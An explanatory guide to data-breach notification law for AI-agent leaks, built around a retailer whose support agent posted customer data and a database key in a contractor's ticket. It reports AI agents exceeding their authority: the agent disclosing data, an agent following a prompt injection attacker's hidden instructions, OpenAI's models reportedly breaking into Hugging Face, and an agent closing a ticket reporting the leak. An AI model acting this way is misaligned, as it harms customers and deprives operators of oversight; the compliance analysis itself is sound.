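The EDPB's worked examples show that who must be notified after a password attack depends on the details of the breach. In one, an attacker stole 1,200 hashed passwords from a cooking website. Hashing turns a password into a string that is very hard to reverse if the method is strong. The users had pseudonyms and the attacker got no contact details, so the EDPB required only internal documentation, although it strongly advised telling the users. In another, attackers tried one trivial password on a bank's customer accounts and got into about 2,000.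 A flaw in the website also disclosed personal details of around 100,000 people. The bank told only the 2,000, but the EDPB said it should notify the authority and all 100,000.

Cybersecurity law bases reporting duties on the damage an incident could do. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in covered sectors to report significant incidents. For cloud services, online marketplaces and certain other digital providers, the European Union's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024) defines the term. One criterion is a successful and suspectedly malicious intrusion that could cause severe operational disruption. A leaked key does not meet this criterion unless someone uses it to get in. Once someone has, the intrusion can qualify even if the intruder is still waiting to disrupt services.

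Other criteria might apply sooner. An incident is also significant if it "is capable of causing" the theft of trade secrets or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If a cloud provider's agent published a working key to its secret source code, the provider might have to report the incident before anyone had used the key.

A shop that sells only its own goods is not on the list of digital providers, but it could be an online marketplace if it also let other traders sell through its site. Under the European Union's *Article 11 Significant incidents with regard to providers of online marketplaces* (2024), a compromise of data related to the marketplace is significant if it is suspected to be malicious, however many users it affects. Other compromises are significant if they affect more than 5% of the marketplace's EU users or more than a million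 of them, whichever is smaller.

### What the retailer's key opens

The engineer disables the key and finds that it gave access to a table with the email addresses and shop passwords of the same 3,000 customers. Storing the passwords in readable form is a separate security failure, and a notification will probably bring it to the regulator's attention.

The California answer now depends on the table. The list of names, email addresses and order histories probably required no notice to the 600 Californians. An email address with a working password is covered, so the retailer must notify them if it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired the table. (Strongly hashed passwords would probably not have had this effect, because a thief could not log in with them.)

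The access records could lead to four different results:

| What the retailer finds | Under the GDPR | Notice to the 600 Californians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete records show only the agent's normal lookups | The key adds little risk, but the list still needs its own assessment | No |
| A stranger tried the key and failed every time | Someone copied the key from the file, so the retailer can hardly call the recipients trustworthy; notify the authority | No |
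| A stranger read the password table | Notify the authority and tell the customers | Yes |
| The database kept no access records | Notify the authority, and tell the customers unless other evidence makes use unlikely | Uncertain; notice is the safer course |

The first result requires records that cover the whole period from when the agent posted the file until the engineer disabled the key and closed the last session. They must show where each connection came from, which tables it read and how many rows it returned. A stranger who connected but read only the product catalogue has not acquired any passwords. The ticket system's records would also help, because nobody can have taken the key from a file that was never opened.

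The absence of strange logins to the shop's own accounts would prove much less, because people reuse passwords and a thief might try them on email accounts or at other shops first. The retailer should reset every shop password at once, but this protects customers only at that shop. Under California's rules, if only login details have leaked, the business may send a short electronic notice telling people to change their password promptly and to protect any other account where they use the same one.

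## Working out which organisation must notify

The Irish retailer runs its own agent and exposed its own customers' data, so the retailer must make any notification. Working out who must notify is harder when several companies supply parts of an agent. A shop's support agent might run on one company's software, send its prompts to a second company's model and track parcels through a third company's service. The first person to notice a leak could work for the shop or any of its three suppliers.

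### Why the agent never notifies

An agent is a tool and not a legal person, so the duty to notify always falls on someone who uses or supplies it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, says that agents have no legal status of their own, though companies may try to blame them for mistakes. The same chapter describes how agents could help data protection officers detect breaches and identify the compromised data. Such an agent could also draft the notification, but the organisation would still be the one making it.

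The ICO accepts that developers and operators do not fully control how agents behave, but points out that they still control whether to deploy them and how much risk to take. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". That seems right for notification in particular, because notifying is not a punishment. Even if an operator could not have predicted what its agent would do, its customers need to know that a stranger has their passwords.

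### From processor to controller to regulator

Under Article 33(2) of the GDPR, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify the controller without undue delay. The controller then decides whether to notify the authority and the people affected.

The controller, not the processor, decides whether a breach is serious enough to report. According to the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, the processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred and then tell the controller. This makes sense because a software supplier may not know whether a list of orders came from a hardware shop or from a seller of HIV tests. The EDPB also recommends that processors send a prompt first notice and add details as they learn them.

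There may be more than one processor. If a shop rents a support agent from a supplier and the agent runs on another company's model, the model provider is usually a sub-processor. The model provider reports a breach to the supplier, the supplier tells the shop, and the shop notifies the regulator. A controller can authorise a processor to file the notification, but the controller remains legally responsible if the filing is late or wrong.

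The operator of an agent is often, but not always, the controller. Suppose a payroll bureau uses an agent to send payslips for 40 client companies, and the agent mixes up two clients' mailing lists. The bureau runs the agent, but it handles the data on its clients' behalf, so it is a processor. It must tell the two clients whose employees' payslips went to the wrong people, and each client has to assess the risk to its own staff. The other 38 clients have nothing to report unless the same fault affected their data.

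American law has a similar chain of notification. In California, a business that owns or licenses the data must notify the affected residents, while one that maintains data for someone else must notify the owner or licensee. Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient data for a hospital must report a breach to the hospital, which must notify the patients.

### Agents built in-house, rented or connected to outside tools

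The AEPD's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), the Spanish original of the guidance described earlier, contains the most detailed official analysis of these roles. If an agent runs entirely on the controller's own machines, no other organisation is involved. But the AEPD expects most agents to use outside services, if only for the language model. An operator that builds its own agent on a hosted model will therefore usually have at least one processor.

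If the operator rents the whole agent, the supplier is a processor for the personal data that the agent handles on the operator's behalf. The operator has to examine the supplier's chain of sub-processors. For processing that could seriously affect people, the AEPD wants evidence beyond the paperwork, such as test results or incidents that other customers have reported.

Outside tools are more complicated, because an agent may use a dozen of them for one task. The AEPD again treats the agent like an employee contacting the service. The table applies the AEPD's examples to a later leak by the outside service, assuming that the operator is the controller.

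| What the agent does | Role of the outside service | If that service later leaks the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up a timetable without identifying the user | None | No personal data have leaked |
| Sends a text without personal data for translation, and the service keeps a history for each user | Processor | It tells the operator |
| Sends customers' personal data to a hosted language model | Processor | It tells the operator |
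| Gets an employee's billing details from a car-hire firm under contract to the employer | Processor | It tells the operator |
| Looks a person up in a public register | Separate controller | It makes its own notification |
| Sends a patient's treatment costs from a clinic to an insurer | Separate controller | It makes its own notification |

The Spanish car-hire example is debatable. A car-hire firm keeps records of its drivers for its own purposes, such as dealing with accidents and traffic fines, which suggests it is a separate controller for at least some of the data. In its guidelines on controllers and processors, the EDPB treats a travel agency, an airline and a hotel chain that exchange data to book a package trip as three separate controllers. An operator that follows the Spanish example might wait for the car-hire firm to report a breach, while the firm thinks it has to notify only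 the regulator.

These roles determine who must notify if the outside service loses the data. If the agent sends the wrong patient's file to the insurer, the clinic has disclosed the file and must assess the breach, even though the insurer is a separate controller.

The AEPD expects controllers to document where an agent's data go, which third parties receive them and what role each one has. After a leak, the operator can use this record to see whom to call. But an agent's actions can make the record out of date. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, for instance to access a news service, and so create a relationship that nobody in the organisation has reviewed. A list of approved services that the software enforces is therefore more reliable than a description of the services the agent is supposed to use.

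### Agents that employees bring in themselves

The ICO warns that employees who experiment with agents may soon process personal data in ways that nobody anticipated. Some of these agents exist only for a single task, so the data protection officer may never hear of them.

Suppose a salesperson connects a personal AI assistant to the company mailbox to summarise customers' complaints, and the assistant forwards a batch of them to a stranger. The company is still the controller, because the salesperson was doing its work with its data. It has to assess the breach even if its policy bans such assistants. If the policy does ban them, the company may have a second breach to assess, because the Dutch authority's view on chatbots is that uploading customers' data against the employer's rules is itself a data breach.

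The company probably has no processor contract with the assistant's supplier. The salesperson accepted the supplier's consumer terms, so the supplier may not know that it holds the company's data. If it discovered a leak, it would presumably write to the salesperson's private email address.

An employee who uses an agent for private purposes, such as copying the customer list for a rival business, would be a controller for that use under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors. The company would still have to deal with the breach, because its data would have been accessed without authorisation.

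### When a supplier becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing for itself counts as a controller for that processing. A supplier can also become a controller lawfully if its customer agrees to share data with it for the supplier's own purposes.

AI suppliers have an obvious incentive to train better models on their customers' data. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation, gives the example of a developer that adapts a model for a business customer and hosts it. If the developer is a processor, it cannot use what people type into that model to train its next one, because training is a new purpose outside the customer's instructions. To use the data that way, it needs the customer to agree to a transfer between two separate controllers.

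Suppose a shop allows the supplier of its support agent to train a new model on customers' chats. If an intruder later steals the training data, the supplier must notify the regulator as the controller of that copy. If the supplier had used the chats without permission, the shop might have a breach of its own to assess, since the supplier arguably had no authority to access them for training.

Regulators are less clear about a model provider that only provides the service its customers pay for. The AEPD treats such a provider as a processor, but the ICO consultation suggests that it will often be a joint controller, deciding the purposes and means of processing together with its customer. Developers choose the training data, the design and many of the safety measures, and a customer who rents a closed model may be unable to understand or change those choices. The ICO looks at who has "genuine,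 real-life influence and control", and a contract that calls the provider a processor does not necessarily make it one.

The ICO is right that labels in a contract are not decisive, but its argument for joint control seems too broad. Few companies could redesign the cloud database they rent either, yet a cloud supplier is normally a processor. The operator decides to let an agent answer complaints and chooses which records it can read, and those decisions contribute more to most leaks than the model's training data does. The Spanish approach therefore fits an ordinary agent service better. Joint control becomes more plausible if the supplier helps decide what the agent is for or what data it collects. For example, a supplier might give every customer's agent a new tool that gathers information about callers from social media, because the supplier and its customers both want better sales leads.

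Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on their respective responsibilities, and the EDPB recommends that they decide in advance which of them will lead on breach notification. Without such an agreement, each may assume the other is notifying. A supplier that wrongly thinks it is a processor may tell its customer about a leak and believe it has done everything the law requires.

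The ICO has not settled its position on controller and processor roles in agentic AI. Its January 2026 report listed uncertainty about these roles among the technology's new risks, but as Inside Privacy notes, the report was neither guidance nor a statement of formal expectations. In October the ICO asked for evidence on questions that include who counts as the controller. The call closed on 20 November and will feed into a statutory code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

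### Rogue employees and rogue agents

News reports often describe a misbehaving agent as "rogue", which invites a comparison with a rogue employee. The leading British case, *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (UK Supreme Court, April 2020), concerned vicarious liability, the rule that an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

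Morrisons asked an internal auditor to pass payroll data to its outside auditors. The employee, who resented an earlier disciplinary warning, did so but secretly kept a copy. In January 2014 he posted the personal details of almost 100,000 colleagues online, including their bank account numbers and salaries, and later sent the data to newspapers. More than 9,000 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

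Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The auditor's job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but the court found that the disclosure was not closely enough connected with his authorised work, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not trying to further his employer's business.

An operator might make the same argument about an agent. Suppose a company tells its agent to send the payroll file to the auditors, and the agent also posts the file on a public website. The company could say that it authorised only the transfer to the auditors.

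But vicarious liability requires another person who committed the wrong. In Morrisons, that was the auditor, who became a controller when he used the data for his own purposes. An AI agent cannot be a controller or commit a legal wrong, so the claimants would sue the company over its own processing, and the company could not argue that the wrong was an employee's.

The comparison also fails because the motives differ. The Supreme Court gave great weight to the auditor's vendetta, whereas an agent that posts a file in the wrong place is usually doing its assigned task badly. A careless employee is the closer comparison, and employers are normally liable for mistakes that employees make while doing their work.

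In a prompt injection attack, the wrongdoer is the attacker, who is not the operator's employee. The employee analogy therefore doesn't fit, though it is more tempting here because an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions no longer serves its operator's ends. The operator's liability would depend on whether its own security was adequate, including whether it should have let an agent with access to the payroll file read untrusted messages.

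Adequate security is also the operator's best defence in other cases. Under Article 82(3) of the GDPR, a controller is not liable for damage if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused it. The EU's Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly. In *GP v juris GmbH* (April 2024), a company kept sending a German lawyer advertising after the lawyer had objected, and blamed someone who had not followed its instructions. The court held that a controller cannot escape liability simply by pointing to a failure by a person acting under its authority. Simply blaming software would probably not work either.

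Morrisons would apply more directly if a human employee had used the agent to carry out the vendetta. If the auditor in that case had told the company's agent to publish the payroll file, the company could argue that he was still acting for himself and had only used the agent as a faster tool.

None of this would affect the duty to notify. Article 33 applies to the controller whether or not it was at fault and whether or not anyone could win damages from it. When the leak happened in 2014, UK companies had no general duty to report data breaches to the regulator. Under today's UK GDPR, Morrisons would have had to report the leak even though it eventually won the case. An operator that delays notification while its lawyers work out who is to blame could avoid paying damages and still be fined for notifying late.

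### Singapore's first AI-related breach

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) has dealt with a case in which a company could have tried to blame AI. In April 2026, Bee Cheng Hiang, which sells barbecued dried meat, exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers. The PDPC said this was the first AI-related breach reported to it (Chee, 2026, *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*).

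An employee asked a generative AI tool to write a program for sending a "mass e-mail using a local list" in batches. The prompt did not tell the tool to hide the recipients' addresses from one another. The program sent each marketing email to 1,000 customers, who could all see the other addresses in their batch. Moving a couple of brackets would have corrected the code.

The employee ran a test but only looked at the activity logs and never opened the test email. The company sent the emails on 25 April and notified the PDPC two days later. It also stopped the mailing, corrected the code and told all affected customers. The PDPC found no evidence that anyone had misused the addresses.

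The PDPC attributed the incident to human error and said that the AI tool had not malfunctioned. It still criticised the company for not testing the code well enough, relying on one employee without any supervisory check, and having no policy on using generative AI at work. The PDPC reasoned similarly in *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd*, which followed an employee's email mistake. It said that organisations "cannot merely rely on the diligence of individual employees" to protect personal data.

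On 2 September the PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking from Bee Cheng Hiang. Chee's account mentions no fine, although the law allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. According to the PDPC's *Undertakings*, the commission may accept an undertaking from an organisation that has "potentially contravened" the law, so accepting one is not a formal finding that the company broke it.

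Bee Cheng Hiang promised an independent technical review of any AI-generated code that involves personal data. It will also send test emails to dummy accounts, write down a procedure for data breaches, train its staff and install a technical block on mass emails that show many addresses in one field. Two employees already check every bulk email before it goes out.

The tool wrote the code, but a person ran it, and the PDPC said that no AI system had processed the addresses, so this was not a leak by an AI agent. The tool's supplier therefore seems to have been neither a controller nor a processor of the customer list. The ICO consultation likewise recognises that a developer may have no role in the processing if it only made a product that someone else uses.

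If an agent had written the program and sent the emails itself, the supplier might have been a processor, with its own duty to tell Bee Cheng Hiang about the breach. But the company would still have had to notify the PDPC, and the criticisms about testing and review would apply at least as strongly, because no employee would have had to send the emails. Similarly, under Singapore's July 2026 guidelines on generative AI, organisations that deploy the technology remain primarily responsible for protecting personal information, according to CADE's *Singapore issues guidance on using personal data in generative AI systems*.

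### Contract terms that matter after a leak

The law decides who must notify, but the operator often depends on its suppliers for the facts. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to clarify controller and processor roles at every layer of an agent's supply chain and to allocate responsibility for security and breaches in their contracts. The GDPR already requires a processor's contract to cover help with breach notification and access for audits. General promises of help leave a lot open, however, and a few specific terms make most of the difference:

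| Term | A weak version | A version that would help after an agent leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as an incident | An intruder gets into the supplier's systems | Also covers the agent disclosing, changing or deleting data without the operator's authority |
| Notice period | "Promptly" after the supplier has confirmed a breach | A fixed number of hours after the supplier first reasonably suspects one, including at weekends |
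| Access to logs | A summary report on request | A full export of the agent log, kept for an agreed time and not deleted after an incident |
| Cooperation | Reasonable help at the operator's expense | A named contact who can also get answers from sub-processors and help with the regulator's questions |
| Indemnity | Covers only the supplier's breach of contract, up to a year's fees | Covers investigation and notification costs when the supplier's part of the system caused the leak, with a higher limit |

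The contract's definition of an incident is easy to overlook. If a rented agent posts a customer list in the wrong ticket, it may have used only the permissions that the operator gave it. If the contract counts only break-ins to the supplier's systems as incidents, the supplier has no contractual duty to report the leak. Its duty under Article 33(2) still applies if it becomes aware of a personal data breach, but it might not recognise the leak as one.

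The notice periods along a supply chain also have to be short enough when added together. If the model provider has 48 hours to tell the agent's supplier, and the supplier has another 48 hours to tell the operator, four days can pass before the operator hears anything. Both companies would have kept to their contracts, but a regulator might still not accept the delay as reasonable.

Logs matter most when the operator rents the whole agent, because the supplier then holds most of the evidence. A supplier may delete detailed logs after 30 days to save money or protect privacy. An operator that learns of a leak in the sixth week after it happened could have a contractual right to logs that no longer exist. The AEPD has advice on what agent logs should record, and an operator can write that advice into the contract.

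An indemnity determines who finally bears the cost. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller or processor responsible for the damage may have to compensate a person in full, and it can then recover the others' shares. That rule does not clearly cover the operator's own costs, such as hiring investigators and writing to customers. If an agent costs €500 a month and the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the operator can recover at most €6,000 under the contract, which might not pay for a week of forensic work. Courts in some countries may also refuse to enforce a promise to pay regulatory fines.

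Small operators usually have to accept a large provider's standard terms, but they can compare providers on these points and give the agent access to less data if the terms are poor. Operators cannot transfer their legal duty by contract, so an operator with a generous indemnity still has to notify on time.

Suppose the Irish retailer had rented its agent and the alert at 18:05 on Friday had gone to the supplier. If the contract required notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, and the supplier's staff had read the alert when it fired, the retailer should have heard by Saturday evening. If the contract instead required notice only after the supplier had confirmed a breach, the supplier could have investigated for several days before telling the retailer, while the database key still worked.

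## When the deadlines start and what must be filed

The Irish retailer's alert fired on Friday at 18:05, and an engineer first read it on Monday at 09:00. Under the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours to notify the authority after it becomes aware of a breach. If the retailer became aware when the alert fired, the deadline is Monday at 18:05, just over nine hours after the engineer read it. If the retailer became aware only when the engineer read the alert, the deadline is Thursday at 09:00.

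### What awareness means

The EDPB regards a controller as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that receives a warning may first investigate briefly to find out whether a breach has happened, and it doesn't count as aware during that time. The investigation must begin as soon as possible and should take long only in exceptional cases.

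According to HSF Kramer, the 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when it finishes investigating. The controller does not need to know how the breach happened or how much harm it will do. It is supposed to assess the risk during the 72 hours, and it cannot delay the start because that assessment is unfinished. The law firm Wyrick Robbins reads the EDPB's worked examples the same way in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, and concludes that companies probably can't delay the deadline by investigating.

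The notification period might therefore start an hour or so later on Monday morning. If the alert reads only "unusual export, 3,000 rows", the engineer has to look at the ticket and check who can read it. Once the engineer sees that the contractor's staff can open the file, the retailer is aware of the breach, even though it does not know whether anyone has opened the file.

### An alert that nobody reads

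An unread alert does not fit the EDPB's definition of awareness well. Monitoring software produces many false alarms, and an organisation can hardly be reasonably certain of something that none of its staff has seen. The EDPB also uses "initial alert" for the point when a controller only suspects an incident, which comes before awareness. On this reading, the retailer's notification period starts on Monday morning.

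But the EDPB says that controllers must act on any initial alert, and that if a breach did occur, a controller that didn't act in time may have failed to notify. Otherwise a company could postpone its deadlines by not checking its alerts.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which would decide the retailer's case, has already judged a company by the date it should have known of a breach. In December 2020 it fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 for notifying a breach late and documenting it poorly. Twitter's American parent, which acted as the Irish company's processor, had recognised a possible breach by 3 January 2019. Someone then missed a step in the internal procedure, and the Irish company's data protection officer heard of the breach only on 7 January. The company notified the regulator the next day. The regulator decided that the Irish company should have been aware of the breach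 by 3 January at the latest.

The retailer can distinguish that case because people at Twitter had read and discussed the report, while nobody at the retailer had seen the alert. But I don't expect that distinction to hold for every alert. If a company sets its monitoring service to page an on-call engineer about exports to outsiders, and the engineer ignores the page, the regulator has a good argument that the company should have known that evening.

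The unread alert is a problem even if the later date is right. In October 2025 the ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 cyberattack. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against its own target of one hour. The ICO treated this delay as inadequate security, not late notice. The retailer left its alert unread for almost 63 hours, so it may also have to explain its weekend cover.

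### The agent's own record of its error

An agent sometimes records its own mistake. Suppose the retailer's agent writes in its log on Friday evening that it has posted a customer file where outsiders can read it. In general, the entry alone should not make the retailer aware of the leak, because a company does not know what is in a log until someone reads it, as with security camera footage. An agent can also report an error that it never made, so someone has to check the entry.

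Operators can miss even serious incidents caused by their own agents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face's public disclosure, according to HSF Kramer.

The answer could change if the organisation has assigned an agent to receive warnings. Suppose an employee of the contractor replies in the ticket on Saturday, "You have sent us your customer list", and attaches a screenshot. The support agent reads the reply, thanks the employee and closes the ticket. The EDPB says there can be "no doubt" that a controller is aware when an outsider presents clear evidence of having received someone's data. Because the retailer chose to have software answer its messages, the reply should arguably count as if a clerk had read it.

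The same reasoning applies to an agent that reviews security alerts at night and has authority to dismiss them. No regulator seems to have decided either point. An operator can avoid the dispute by sending a person on duty any message or log entry that mentions misdirected data.

### Whose knowledge counts under HIPAA

HIPAA is more explicit on this question. Under 45 CFR 164.404, a hospital discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The hospital also counts as knowing whatever a workforce member or agent knows or should have known, unless that person committed the breach. The federal common law of agency determines who is an agent.

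This rule fits software badly because agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it. Even if a court accepted that an AI agent could be a legal agent, its knowledge would usually not count, because the rule excludes the knowledge of whoever committed the breach. An AI agent that sent a patient's file to the wrong clinic, for example, would itself have committed the breach. Treating AI agents as legal agents could therefore matter only if a second agent, such as a monitoring program, detected the error.

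The reasonable diligence standard makes most of this analysis unnecessary. A hospital is treated as discovering the breach on Saturday if a careful hospital would have read the alert that day, whatever the legal status of its software. A weekend's delay also matters less under HIPAA than under rules with shorter deadlines, because HIPAA allows up to 60 days for notification.

Agency law has a larger effect on companies that supply AI agents. A supplier is a legal person and can be the hospital's legal agent if the hospital has enough control over how the supplier works. Suppose a supplier discovers a leak on 1 March and tells the hospital on 30 April, the last day HIPAA allows. If the supplier is an independent contractor, the hospital has until 29 June to notify patients. If the supplier is the hospital's legal agent, the hospital's 60 days also start on 1 March and end on 30 April.

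Under the GDPR, by contrast, the EDPB considers a controller aware "in principle" once its processor has informed it. The Twitter decision shows that a controller cannot always rely on this, at least when the processor belongs to the same corporate group and their shared procedure fails.

### The main deadlines

Two EU laws in the table apply only to particular businesses. DORA is the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software products. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) gives the same date for new duties on manufacturers of connected products.

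| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | The controller becomes aware of a breach, unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible; without undue delay for individuals at high risk | Data protection authority; individuals | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers, contact point, likely consequences, measures |
| NIS2 | A covered organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | National incident response team or authority | Suspected malice and cross-border effects first; then severity and impact; finally the cause |
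| DORA | A financial firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; next report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month later | Financial supervisor | Basic facts first; then impact and recovery; finally cause and costs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer becomes aware of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting its product's security | 24 hours and 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notice for an incident | National incident response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA; affected users | Product affected, nature of the flaw or incident, fixes and advice |
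| HIPAA | A health organisation discovers a breach or should have done | No later than 60 days; for breaches affecting under 500 people, the department's copy can wait until 60 days after the year ends | Patients; US health department; media if over 500 residents of one state are affected | What happened and when, types of information, protective steps, the organisation's response, contacts |
| California | A business discovers a breach or receives notice of one | 30 days; sample notice to the Attorney General within 15 days of telling residents, if over 500 are affected | Residents; Attorney General | Notice under prescribed headings |
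| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A US-listed company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days | Securities and Exchange Commission, and so the public | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| Singapore | An organisation assesses a breach as notifiable | Three calendar days; affected individuals as soon as practicable | PDPC; individuals facing significant harm | How the breach happened, when the organisation learned of it, numbers, possible harm, remedies |

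When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Under the American securities rule, the four days begin when the company decides that investors would consider the incident important, so an unread alert cannot start them. But the company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Singapore also counts from the end of the organisation's assessment and expects the assessment to be quick.

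Whether an unread alert starts the clock matters most under the laws with a 24-hour deadline. Suppose the retailer also ran a marketplace that NIS2 covers, and the leak was a significant incident. If the clock started with the alert, the retailer's early warning would have been due on Saturday at 18:05, before anyone knew there was anything to report, rather than on Tuesday at 09:00, 24 hours after the engineer read the alert.

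HSF Kramer advises organisations to assume that several deadlines are running at once. A bank whose agent leaks customer data might have to notify its financial supervisor on the first day and the data protection authority by the third. The first notice would cover the bank's systems and services, and the second would cover the risk to its customers, so the bank can reuse the chronology of the incident but not the whole text.

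### Changes pending in December 2026

Three proposals would change these deadlines, and none of them is yet in force.

The European Commission's proposal to raise the GDPR's notification threshold to high risk would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The member states agreed their position in October, but Parliament has not yet agreed its own. A page by the security company Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, lists the file as awaiting a committee decision, with the latest amendments dated 27 July. According to LexBlog, the proposal would also have the EDPB prepare a common template, and ENISA would pilot a single system for filing under several laws.

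The extra day may matter less than the other changes. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomed it but said it "in practice will make very little difference for most companies". First reports would still be brief, because companies need longer than four days to collect the details. That seems right for a complicated intrusion, but for a small agent leak, an extra working day could be enough to get the contractor's access records and find there is nothing to notify.

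In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will give covered organisations 72 hours to report a qualifying incident, counted from when they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report that they have paid a ransom. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that it was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

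The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is nearly through Parliament, would require an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, both copied to the National Cyber Security Centre. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would then have to identify and inform customers the incident had probably harmed. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

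### Counting hours over a weekend

Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general regulation on time limits, applies to the GDPR. It counts Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays as part of a period unless a law provides otherwise (EUR-Lex, 1971). A period that ends on a weekend normally continues to the end of the next working day, unless it is expressed in hours. If the retailer had become aware on Thursday at 10:00, its 72 hours would have ended on Sunday.

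The regulation also excludes the hour in which the triggering event occurs. Strictly, a period that starts with the 18:05 alert runs from 19:00 on Friday to 19:00 on Monday, and one that starts with the engineer's reading at 09:00 on Monday ends at 10:00 on Thursday.

Another provision could give the retailer more time, because it requires any period of "two days or more" to include at least two working days. There is only one full working day between Friday evening and Monday evening, so a lawyer could argue that the deadline moves to Tuesday. The wording gives this argument some support, because the rule on weekend endings expressly excludes periods in hours and this provision does not. But the regulation treats hours and days as different units, and the GDPR's drafters chose hours. The retailer could use the argument to defend a late notice but shouldn't rely on it when deciding when to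 file.

The UK counts in the same way. Article 4A of the UK GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 4A GDPR Periods of time*, refers to the same EU regulation. DORA's detailed rules let some smaller financial firms file by noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend. Banks cannot use that extension for their first two reports.

### The retailer's timetable

The retailer's safest course is to file by 18:05 on Monday. The later deadline is probably correct, but the retailer is unlikely to learn anything by Thursday that would justify risking a dispute over which deadline applies. It already knows that outsiders could read the file and that the key in it opened a table of passwords.

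In the first hour, the engineer disables the key, closes its sessions, stops the agent and removes the file from the ticket, after saving the agent log and the access records. By midday, the data protection officer should know which people and data the leak involves. The retailer asks the contractor whether any person or automated system opened the file. It resets the shop passwords that afternoon and submits the first notice to Ireland's Data Protection Commission by the end of the working day.

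The Commission is the right recipient even if some of the 2,400 EU customers live in France or Germany. Under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases, a company established in the EU notifies the lead authority in the country of its main establishment. The EDPB recommends that the notice name the other member states whose residents are probably affected. A company without an EU establishment must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live.

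California's 30-day deadline gives the retailer more time, if it has to notify the 600 Californians at all. The 30 days end on a Wednesday if counted from Monday, or on a Sunday if counted from the alert. The retailer would also have to send the Attorney General a sample copy of the notice, because more than 500 residents would receive it.

### What a first notice should state

A first notice can be short. The GDPR accepts approximate numbers, and the EDPB says that missing figures should not delay it. The retailer could fill in the four required items as follows:

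| Required item | What the retailer can write on Monday | What it may add later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature of the breach | An automated support agent posted an export in a ticket that a contractor's staff could read. It contained names, email addresses and order histories of about 3,000 customers, and a key to a table with their shop passwords | Whether anyone opened the file or used the key |
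| Contact point | The data protection officer's name, telephone number and email address | Any change |
| Likely consequences | Scam emails about real orders; misuse of passwords here or on other sites if someone used the key | A revised assessment of the risk |
| Measures | The retailer has stopped the agent, removed the file, disabled the key and reset the passwords | The contractor's answers and permanent changes to the agent's access |

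No item in the GDPR's list is specific to AI, but a few extra facts would help the authority understand an agent leak. The retailer should say whether the agent is still running anywhere, what it could do without approval and which companies supply its software and model. It should also say whether it has ruled out prompt injection, since an attack might have reached other companies that use the same agent. The EDPB suggests naming a processor that caused a breach, particularly if the same failure affected many other controllers.

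The notice should describe what the agent did without saying why. The retailer can check on Monday that the agent posted the file. Saying that the agent malfunctioned would be speculation, and it may look evasive if the investigation later finds that an employee had given the agent access to every ticket. The retailer should also give both times, 18:05 on Friday and 09:00 on Monday, so that if the Commission decides that the earlier one counts, the retailer will already have disclosed the unread alert.

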